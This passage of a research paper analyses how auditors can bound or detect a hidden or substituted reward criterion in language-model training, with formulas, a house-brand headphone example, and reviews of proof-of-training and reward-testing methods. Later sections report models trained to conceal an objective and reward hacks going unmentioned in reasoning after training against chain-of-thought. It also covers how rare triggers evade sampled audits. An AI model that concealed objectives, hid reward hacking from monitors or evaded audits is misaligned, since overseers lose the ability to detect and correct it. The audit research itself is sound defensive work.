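With $\beta = 0.05$, $R = 1$ and $F = 2$, the limit is 0.017. The impartial-advice component has a weight of 0.1, almost six times the limit, so it fails. If it had passed, no substitution could have raised a behaviour from 1% to more than 2%, or from 10% to more than 18.2%.

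The next table gives the limit for other choices, with $R = 1$ and every value rounded down.

| $\beta$ | $F = 1.1$ | $F = 2$ | $F = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0047 | 0.034 | 0.115 |
| 0.05 | 0.0023 | 0.017 | 0.057 |
| 0.01 | 0.00047 | 0.0034 | 0.011 |
| 0.001 | 0.000047 | 0.00034 | 0.0011 |

A weight of 0.1 passes only with the strongest penalty and the most tolerant auditor.

The retailer could pass at $F = 2$ by lowering the weight to 0.017, but this also weakens the honest version of the criterion. A component that passes can favour one response over another by a factor of at most $\sqrt{F}$, here 1.41. In the headphone example, a model trained without the third criterion recommends the house brand 37% of the time. The honest criterion lowers that to 15% at a weight of 0.1, but only to 33% at 0.017. Replacing it with "favours the operator's products" would raise the figure to 71%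 at a weight of 0.1 and to 43% at 0.017.

The other way to pass is to keep the weight and raise $\beta$ to 0.29, which weakens the effect of every component. The largest factor by which helpfulness could favour one response over another would fall from 485 million to 32.

If several criteria are confidential, the limit has to apply to the sum of their $wR$ values. Otherwise the retailer could pass by splitting a component into smaller ones.

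An auditor may ask how far the deployed policy can be from one trained without the component, instead of from one trained on the declared criterion. The component then counts as an addition, so the limit on $w$ doubles, to 0.034 in the example. This comparison doesn't assume that the declared criterion was a good one.

An auditor can also use the bound in reverse, to estimate what an honest run would have done. Suppose the deployed assistant recommends the house brand to 71% of the customers who ask for headphones. With a weight of 0.1, the declared criterion could have led to any rate from 4% to 99%, so the auditor can infer almost nothing about whether a substitution took place. If the weight were 0.017 and the measured rate 43%, the honest rate would have to lie between 28% and 60%.

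### Limits on the lost reward

An auditor may also want to know how much worse the substituted policy can be by the declared standard. The third section derived one limit from the KL divergence:

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{int}}) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}) \le \frac{w^2R^2}{2\beta}$$

A second limit comes from total variation. Let $J'$ be the objective after the substitution. It differs from $J$ in only one component, so $J'(\pi) = J(\pi) + w\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\delta]$, where $\delta$ is the new score minus the old. Writing this equation for each of the two policies and subtracting gives

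$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{int}}) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}) = w\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{sub}}[\delta] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{int}}[\delta]\big) - \big(J'(\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}) - J'(\pi_{\mathrm{int}})\big)$$

The last bracket cannot be negative, because the substituted policy maximises $J'$. Leaving it out can therefore only raise the right-hand side. Since $\delta$ lies between $-R$ and $R$, its average can differ between the policies by at most $2R$ times their total variation, which is at most $\tanh(s/2)$. Hence

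$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{int}}) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{sub}}) \le 2wR \tanh\frac{s}{2}$$

For the impartial-advice component, the KL argument limits the loss to 0.10 and the total-variation argument limits it to 0.15. The actual loss in the headphone example is 0.039. Much of the looseness in the total-variation limit comes from omitting the bracket, which is 0.033 in this example. Without it, the loss would appear to be 0.072.

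The KL limit is smaller than the total-variation limit until $s$ reaches about 3.8. Above that, the KL limit keeps growing with $s$, while the total-variation limit never exceeds $2wR$. With $\beta = 0.001$, the KL limit is 5 and the total-variation limit is 0.2.

For a component that passes the weight test, the KL limit becomes $\beta(\ln F)^2/8$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $F = 2$, the limit is 0.003, a tiny fraction of the best achievable value of about 1.3. Yet a substitution within this limit raised the house brand's share from 33% to 43%. A developer who watches only the declared reward would probably miss this change.

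### Why the same numbers cannot promise more

No rule that uses only $w$, $R$ and $\beta$ can safely accept a weight above the limit. A reversed criterion can reach the bound exactly, so it could break the promise at any such weight, and the auditor would see the same three numbers as in an honest run.

The limits on lost reward can be tightened slightly more. At $s = 2$, the exact KL limit from the third section lowers the maximum loss from 0.10 to 0.084. Some substitution causes a loss that large, so this limit cannot be lowered further either.

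A stronger promise needs more information, such as the declared scores of particular responses.

### What a passing weight does not rule out

The bound limits how far a hidden criterion can shift the policy, but not in which direction. If the declared criterion would have led to house-brand recommendations 15.2% of the time, substituting a hidden criterion at a weight of 0.1 could produce any rate from 0.3% to 90.7%. The auditor cannot tell from the weights whether the hidden criterion favours the operator, its competitors or shorter replies.

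The bound also does not distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. At $F = 2$, a change that doubles the odds of a reply giving the wrong dose of a medicine passes, even though it could injure people, just as a change that doubles the odds of a reply using bullet points does.

The guarantee also covers only the shift away from the intended policy, which may itself be unsafe. If the declared criteria would produce an assistant that pushes expensive warranties in 40% of its replies, a component with zero weight passes the test, but the assistant still pushes warranties.

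Finally, a substitution can affect some prompts more than others. Suppose the replacement agrees with the declared criterion except when a customer mentions a product recall, which happens in one of every 1,000 conversations. With $s = 2$, the rate of some behaviour could rise from 10% to 85.8% in those conversations and stay at 10% in the rest. The average rate would rise only to 10.08%. If the auditor estimated it from 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, the standard error would be 0.3 percentage points, about four times the increase. The average loss of declared reward would be below 0.0001.

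### How useful is the guarantee?

The bound's main strength is that it covers criteria nobody has thought of. Suppose a hidden criterion rewards a behaviour only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. An auditor testing the assistant would probably never type that phrase, but the bound still applies to prompts that contain it. It also applies when the criterion is a neural network that even its developers cannot explain. The calculation takes seconds and does not require the auditor to interpret anything, so disputed wording and misleading labels do not affect it.

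One argument against the test is that it is hard to pass at the KL coefficients developers use. At $\beta = 0.001$, few developers would bother to include a component small enough to pass at $F = 2$. A component with an ordinary weight fails whether its criterion is honest or dishonest, so failure is weak evidence of harm.

A pass can also give little reassurance. If an assistant answers 10 million questions about headphones, the rise from 33% to 43% at a weight of 0.017 adds about a million house-brand recommendations. If it gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100,000, doubling the odds adds about 100 cases in 10 million conversations. Whether a factor of 2 is acceptable depends on the number of conversations and the harm in each, which the formula doesn't include.

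The test is most useful for a minor confidential component in a run with a strong KL penalty. In that case it can show that the component is too small to matter much, so the auditor can focus on the larger ones. It cannot be the only check on a component that the developer needs to be influential.

### What access auditors have to training settings

Even this limited test requires the true settings, and current audits seldom provide them in a form that an auditor can verify. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most capable AI systems:

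| Level | Information about training | Main weakness | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | The company's own attestations about its training processes | Auditors largely take the company's statements at face value | Achievable now |
| Moderate | Samples of training logs and subsets of training data | Auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
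| High | Detailed logs with cryptographic "proof of training" | Very sophisticated deception could still succeed | Possibly early 2027 |
| Very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

A developer who silently replaces a criterion is deceiving the auditor, so the proposition needs the high level, which Brundage and colleagues considered technically and organisationally infeasible when they wrote. Their non-exhaustive list of information that auditors might receive includes hyperparameters (settings such as $\beta$) and training procedures, but has no separate entry for the criteria that a reward scores.

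Companies and auditors also disagree about access in general. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the dispute as unresolved, with companies citing trade secrets and privacy. Its example is the investigation that followed a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

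Goyal and colleagues then measured how far auditors can make up for limited access with more queries or computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups, but access was decisive for detecting that a developer had reported the model's answer to a different input. A weight-only audit uses none of these three resources. It relies on records of training, and Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to include documentation and logs.

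In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for such arrangements (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what these evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. A weight-only audit could avoid much of this conflict because its public result can be a single number $F$, which reveals neither the criteria nor their individual weights.

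### Proving a setting without showing the criterion

The simplest record is a signed statement. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims that include a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds. A developer could add $w$, $R$ and $\beta$. An auditor could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the recorded values, but not that the run had used them.

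To show that, somebody has to repeat part of the training. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) study the case where a client pays a company to fine-tune a model. The company records every training step and saves a full checkpoint at regular intervals, then seals the records before it learns which steps the auditor will check. The auditor restores a checkpoint, repeats the chosen steps and compares the results bit by bit. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, a random audit caught a false report of how far one step had moved the parameters.

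The chance of catching a deviation depends on how many steps it affects. If an auditor picks 10 of 200 steps at random, the chance of picking at least one altered step is 5% if one was altered, 23% if five were and 41% if ten were. A false reward weight applied throughout would be easier to catch, because every step would be wrong and replaying any one of them would be enough.

Xia and colleagues also tried checking the most unusual-looking steps first. When five steps used four times the agreed learning rate, this method needed 19 checks instead of 74 for a 90% chance of picking one of them. When the company had skipped five updates instead, the method needed 92 checks in two runs out of three, which is more than random selection needs. The reproducibility settings and record-keeping required for exact replay also slowed training of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%.

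In that method the auditor sees the model and its training data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method designed to reveal less. The software stores compact fingerprints of the parameters before and after each update, and replays a random sample of updates to check that they followed a declared function. The outside verifier receives a certificate that does not disclose the training technique. Training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 19% longer. The practical version is reliable only if the trainer cannot tamper with a disguised program that signs the records. The certificate can show that the same function governed every update, but to verify a reward weight, an auditor would also need the developer to prove that this function contains a weight of, say, 0.017.

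A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could in principle establish both that a hidden number is below some limit and that a training run used that number. The first is a standard use of the technique, but the second takes far more computation. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) call it impractical for language models, citing an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes of proving time for each training step of a much smaller image network. Their own method proves properties of the finished model, such as its average error on texts that the auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the parameters. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds. These proofs do not verify the settings used to train the model.

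Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. They report proofs that tie a model to declared hyperparameters and take 17 to 31 seconds per step, or roughly five to nine hours for 1,000 steps. However, their method covers fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters, and it uses approximate arithmetic. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes proofs of training as prototypes.

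Secure hardware is another option. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a client uses protected areas of a processor to check that a company used the agreed data, model and hyperparameters, without seeing the model's parameters. But the client chose the data and settings, whereas the retailer's auditor has to check somebody else's choices. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose tamper-proof AI chips with an extra processor that could confirm which training techniques a developer used without revealing the details. A number such as a weight is much easier to check than a purpose, and they warn that it would be very hard to verify privately that nobody had trained a model to underperform on safety tests.

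With any of these methods, confirming the settings would not be enough to detect a replaced criterion. Xia and colleagues exclude a similar case from their audit, in which the company trains on harmful data but records it correctly. In reinforcement learning, the recorded data would include each component's scores. An auditor could take the third component's scores as given and repeat the clipping, the weighted sum, the penalty and the update, and a reversed criterion would still pass. The replay would, however, show the auditor which responses the third component had scored highly. A retailer that wanted to keep even this secret would need secure hardware or a zero-knowledge proof.

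## What does checking the criterion itself add?

An auditor can learn far more from the scores revealed by replaying training than from the weights. For an assistant that recommends the house brand to 71% of headphone customers, the weights alone show only that the honest rate is between 4% and 99%. With the scores, the auditor can estimate it at about 15%.

An auditor can be given three further kinds of access: scores on sampled responses, the criterion itself (its text, code or judge model), and a pair of policies, one trained on the declared criterion and the other on its replacement. Each lets the auditor replace a worst-case value in the bound with a measurement. As before, $\delta$ is a response's new score minus its old one.

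| Access | What the auditor can measure | Largest possible value | Value for the headphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on sampled responses | Variance of $\delta$ | 1 | 0.22 |
| Scores on sampled responses | Covariance of $\delta$ with recommending the house brand | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| The criterion | Range of $\delta$ | 2 | 1.3 |
| Both trained policies | Shift in the log-odds | 4 nats | 2.6 nats |

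### From scores to the honest rate

Training records contain only the scores that the component actually gave. To calculate $\delta$, the auditor also has to score the same responses by the declared criterion, perhaps by asking people how impartial each reply is. The closed form then recovers the intended policy from samples of the deployed one:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{int}}(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{sub}}\big[\mathbf{1}_S\, e^{-w\delta/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{sub}}\big[e^{-w\delta/\beta}\big]}$$

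A reply counts for less if the replacement favoured it and for more if the replacement disfavoured it. Out of 1,000 replies from the substituted assistant, about 707 recommend the house brand, and each counts as 0.30 of a reply. The other 293 count as 4.06 each. The adjusted total is 1,401, of which house-brand recommendations make up 213, or 15.2%. The standard error of this share is about 0.9 percentage points.

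This estimate assumes that training reached the exact optimum, and its accuracy depends on the auditor's own scoring. If the raters misjudge the gap in impartiality between two replies by 0.1, the estimated log-odds are off by 0.2 nats. At $\beta = 0.001$ the same mistake would put them off by 10 nats, so a weak KL penalty makes this estimate less reliable as well as weakening the bound.

An auditor who has the criterion itself can score replies that no policy wrote, such as two copies of one recommendation that differ only in the brand. This is the most direct way to look for extreme values of $\delta$. The range the auditor finds is still only a lower bound on the true range, unless the criterion is a rule simple enough for the auditor to work out every score it can give.

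An auditor with access to both policies doesn't need $\delta$. With 1,000 replies from each, the auditor could measure the headphone shift as 2.6 nats, give or take about 0.2. The measurement would also be valid under GRPO, and the auditor could repeat it on prompts outside the training set. However, this method requires a second training run with the declared criterion.

If the auditor can also read the probabilities that the two policies give to particular responses, they can use the closed form to work out what the hidden component rewarded. Multiplying the shift between replies B and A by $\beta$ gives $2.6 \times 0.05 = 0.13$. Dividing by the weight of 0.1 gives 1.3, the difference in $\delta$ between the two replies.

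### What a sample can miss

Suppose the auditor scores 3,000 replies from the intended policy, and the declared and replacement criteria agree on every one. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the replies on which they disagree have a total probability below 0.1%. The replacement might still raise the score of those replies by the full range, which would multiply their odds by $e^s$. At $s = 2$ their probability could reach only 0.7%, but at $s = 10$ it could reach 96%.

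To be equally confident that the undetected replies stay below 1% after the substitution, the auditor would need about 2,200 samples at $s = 2$ and 6.5 million at $s = 10$. The number grows roughly in proportion to $e^s$, so sampling gives the strongest guarantee for components that were already fairly weak.

It also helps to sample from the deployed policy, because training has made the replies that the replacement favours more common there. The rare reply that a parsing error scored as 10, for example, would dominate the deployed policy's output, and an auditor would see it almost at once. But the deployed policy rarely produces replies that the replacement discouraged. An honest warning that belongs in 10% of replies could appear in only 0.2% of them at $s = 2$, and a few hundred samples might not contain one. The auditor could look for such replies in samples from the reference policy,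 which was not trained to avoid them.

### Do labelled scores measure what their labels say?

ArmoRM, a public reward model, gives each response 19 labelled scores, including helpfulness, safety and verbosity. A small network sets the weight of each score based on the prompt, so an auditor has no fixed list of weights to check.

An informal audit first tested the separate scores on 800 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public preference data. A score passed if it ranked the response people preferred above the other in at least 65% of pairs, with a statistically significant and meaningful difference. Only readability passed, at 71.1%. The safety score matched people's preferences in 52.0% of pairs, and the helpfulness score in 42.9%, which is worse than chance.

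These figures don't prove that the labels are wrong. Some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, and the audit pooled their choices. A refusal can be both less harmful and less helpful, so even a perfect helpfulness score might fail this test. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs that mostly isolate particular abilities, 17 of the 19 scores passed and safety reached 85.1%.

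A stricter test used 200 pairs that people had rated as clearly different in helpfulness but similar in correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The more helpful response had the higher helpfulness score in 67.0% of these pairs, the higher safety score in 71.0% and the higher engagement score in 72.0%. With so few pairs, gaps of four or five points could be chance, but the component labelled "safety" evidently rewards much of what people call helpfulness. The verbosity score matched its label much better, and was higher for the more verbose response in 95.0% of pairs that differed mainly in verbosity.

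Many of the scores are also correlated. Across 1,600 responses, the rank correlation was 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness, and 0.86 between safety and honesty. If two such scores have the same scale, swapping them would leave $\delta$ small for most responses, and the policy would usually change much less than the bound allows.

A mislabelled component can pass a check if one response in each pair is better in every way, so an auditor who wants to check a label needs pairs that differ in the labelled quality and in little else.

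### A length penalty that changed confidence

Even a criterion that does exactly what its label says can have effects that the label does not mention. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied what happens when developers correct a reward for one unwanted feature, such as a preference for long answers. Training may then favour another unwanted feature that tends to occur with the first. (The "substitution" in their title means this redirection, not the replacement of a criterion.)

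They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO, a reward model and a KL coefficient of 0.02. For a response of $n$ tokens they subtracted $\lambda n/100$ from the reward, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times. These are the averages at the two ends:

| Measure | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence that the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
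| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

The penalty was very strong. In the closed form, each extra token at $\lambda = 8$ would lower a response's log-probability by $0.08/0.02 = 4$ nats before normalisation. That is as much as the largest shift that replacing the impartial-advice component can cause in a whole response. GRPO rescales rewards, so the actual effect differed, but a weight-only audit could not have ruled out side effects.

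The covariance formula suggests why confidence rose. Hedging takes words, so the model's shorter answers may also tend to be its more confident ones. If they are, a length penalty makes confident answers more likely even though no reward component scores confidence. The penalty's code only counts tokens, so an auditor could not predict this side effect by reading it. The auditor would have to measure how length and confidence vary together in the policy's own answers.

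A fixed test set can give the wrong covariance. Suppose the set has equal numbers of short and long answers, and 60% of each are confident. The covariance between length and confidence is then zero, so a length penalty seems to have no effect on confidence. But suppose the policy also writes short and long answers equally often, and 80% of its short answers are confident but only 40% of its long ones. A penalty that doubles the odds of a short answer then raises the overall share of confident answers from 60% to 67%.

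Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can rule out such a problem, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. They construct four reference policies and keep the reward, the correction and the test set the same for all four, so every score on the test set is also the same. After training, however, one policy has improved cleanly, one has improved but also picked up an unwanted feature, one has picked up such a feature without improving, and one has simply become worse.

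Unlike the weight-only bound, a measured side effect may not carry over to a different starting model, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with at least two reference policies.

The paper proves that an auditor can tell the four outcomes apart by measuring true quality and each unwanted feature in responses from the policies trained with and without the correction. In practice, it suggests using a short training run, or choosing the highest-scoring of several samples, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. These checks can still miss an unwanted feature that nobody thought to list, or a change that leaves a feature's average the same, for instance if half the answers become more confident and half become less confident.

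Pooling prompts can also hide a failure. The team re-examined a published length correction on five reward models. It appeared to work across all prompts, where the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, four of the models now had a negative correlation, and in three of them it was stronger than the correlation before the correction. Score differences between prompts cancel from the optimal policy, so an auditor should calculate the variance and covariance of $\delta$ separately for each prompt.

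The team surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to establish a clean improvement. Twelve showed better results on the trained policy's own responses but did not check the necessary range of other features.

### Testing a reward before training

It takes less work to find a faulty reward before anyone trains on it. *HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests rewards for agents that search for documents and cite them. It takes a recorded response, breaks one rule while keeping the question and the answer the same, and checks whether the reward falls. The attack succeeds if the altered version scores at least as high as the original. In the closed form, the reward contributes exactly the difference between the two scores, divided by $\beta$, to the log-odds between the two versions.

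The team's starting reward had seven terms, including answer quality (weight 1.15), grounding in evidence (1.05) and a general penalty for signs of cheating (0.55). Two of the attacks, deleting every search and citing a document that doesn't exist, failed on all 593 questions. The true success rate could still be as high as 0.5% at 95% confidence, and the team reports that limit alongside the observed rate of zero.

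The third attack replaced a citation with a real document that the agent had never retrieved. It succeeded on 4.3% of questions when the test used the first altered version it generated, and on 6.7% when it used the highest-scoring of up to eight. An extra penalty of 1.2 for such citations stopped every attack, but 3.2% still succeeded at half that penalty.

A reward with more penalties did worse, with 3.4% of attacks succeeding. In one recorded case, the false citation raised the starting reward by 0.81, and the new penalty of 1.2 turned this gain into a loss of 0.39. But the larger reward also had a penalty of 0.8 for citing documents that the benchmark's annotators had not marked as evidence, and this penalty applied to the original answer. Changing the citation removed it, so the altered answer scored 0.41 higher than the original, which an auditor who tested only the new penalty would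 have missed.

The team then trained two models that differed only in whether the reward included the extra penalty of 1.2. On three benchmarks with 256 questions each, the model trained with the penalty scored 2.0 points higher on citation precision and 1.7 points lower on unsupported citations. Its answer accuracy met the team's standard for "no worse" on two of the three benchmarks.

These gains are hard to attribute to the penalty. Although it had the largest weight in the reward, it applied to only 18 of the 58,368 training responses (0.03%). Those 18 fell into seven GRPO groups, and in two of the groups every response incurred the penalty, so normalisation cancelled it entirely. The penalised model also showed no reduction in the violation itself, which was already extremely rare. With one run for each reward, the gains could come from ordinary variation between runs.

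Exact edits work when a rule determines which version is worse. For neural reward models, *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead applies ten kinds of realistic disturbance, such as typing errors in the prompt or a different style of response, and measures how much the model's confidence in the better response falls. A statistical test then checks whether the average fall is larger than chance would explain and exceeds a margin the user sets. Because the test uses an average, it could miss a few badly scored responses.

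### Finding an objective that nobody declared

In 2025 Anthropic set up an auditing game to test whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective. It trained a model to do whatever the model believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. The model had learned about reward models from synthetic documents that described invented biases, such as higher scores for recipes containing chocolate. Further training reinforced some of these biases and taught the model not to reveal its objective. The model also acted on biases that the documents had described but the later training had not reinforced.

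Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective.

Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps, especially since the successful teams had both the parameters and the data. But the model also generalised to biases that training had not reinforced, which matters for an audit of reward components. Even a complete list of what training had rewarded would not have included them, and an auditor could find them only by studying the trained model or the documents it had learned from.

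### Reading the bound backwards

An auditor can also start from a change in behaviour and ask how strong a component must have been to cause it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a suitable case, a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

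*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.

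Both shares are percentages of reward hacks, not of all responses, so the corresponding odds compare silent hacks with openly described ones. These two sets of responses don't overlap, so for any one prompt the bound applies to their odds even if the total number of hacks changes. The log-odds rose by 1.5 nats, from −2.07 to −0.56.

If the penalty was an added component and training reached the exact optimum, its $s$ must have been at least 1.5. With a range of 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.05, that would mean a weight of at least 0.076. If the penalty replaced another criterion of the same weight and range, an $s$ of 0.76 would be enough.

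The actual weight, range and KL coefficient are unknown, so this result can't be checked against them. The calculation also treats the shares as coming from a single prompt. Google's figures presumably combine many tasks, and silent hacks may be common on some tasks and open hacks on others. If so, the normalisers no longer cancel, and an added component with an $s$ of 0.76 could produce the same overall change.

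Comparing the start and end of a run also includes the effect of every other reward component. Google has some evidence that the penalty was responsible for the change, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring. However, each condition was run only once.

Such mistakes have happened elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the written reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second independent incident of its kind at the company.

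An auditor who read the shortcut penalty's text might have found nothing wrong, because the mistake was in which part of the model's output the penalty scored. A component's name, weight and wording can all stay the same while its input changes. To catch this, the auditor needs a record of the exact text each component received.
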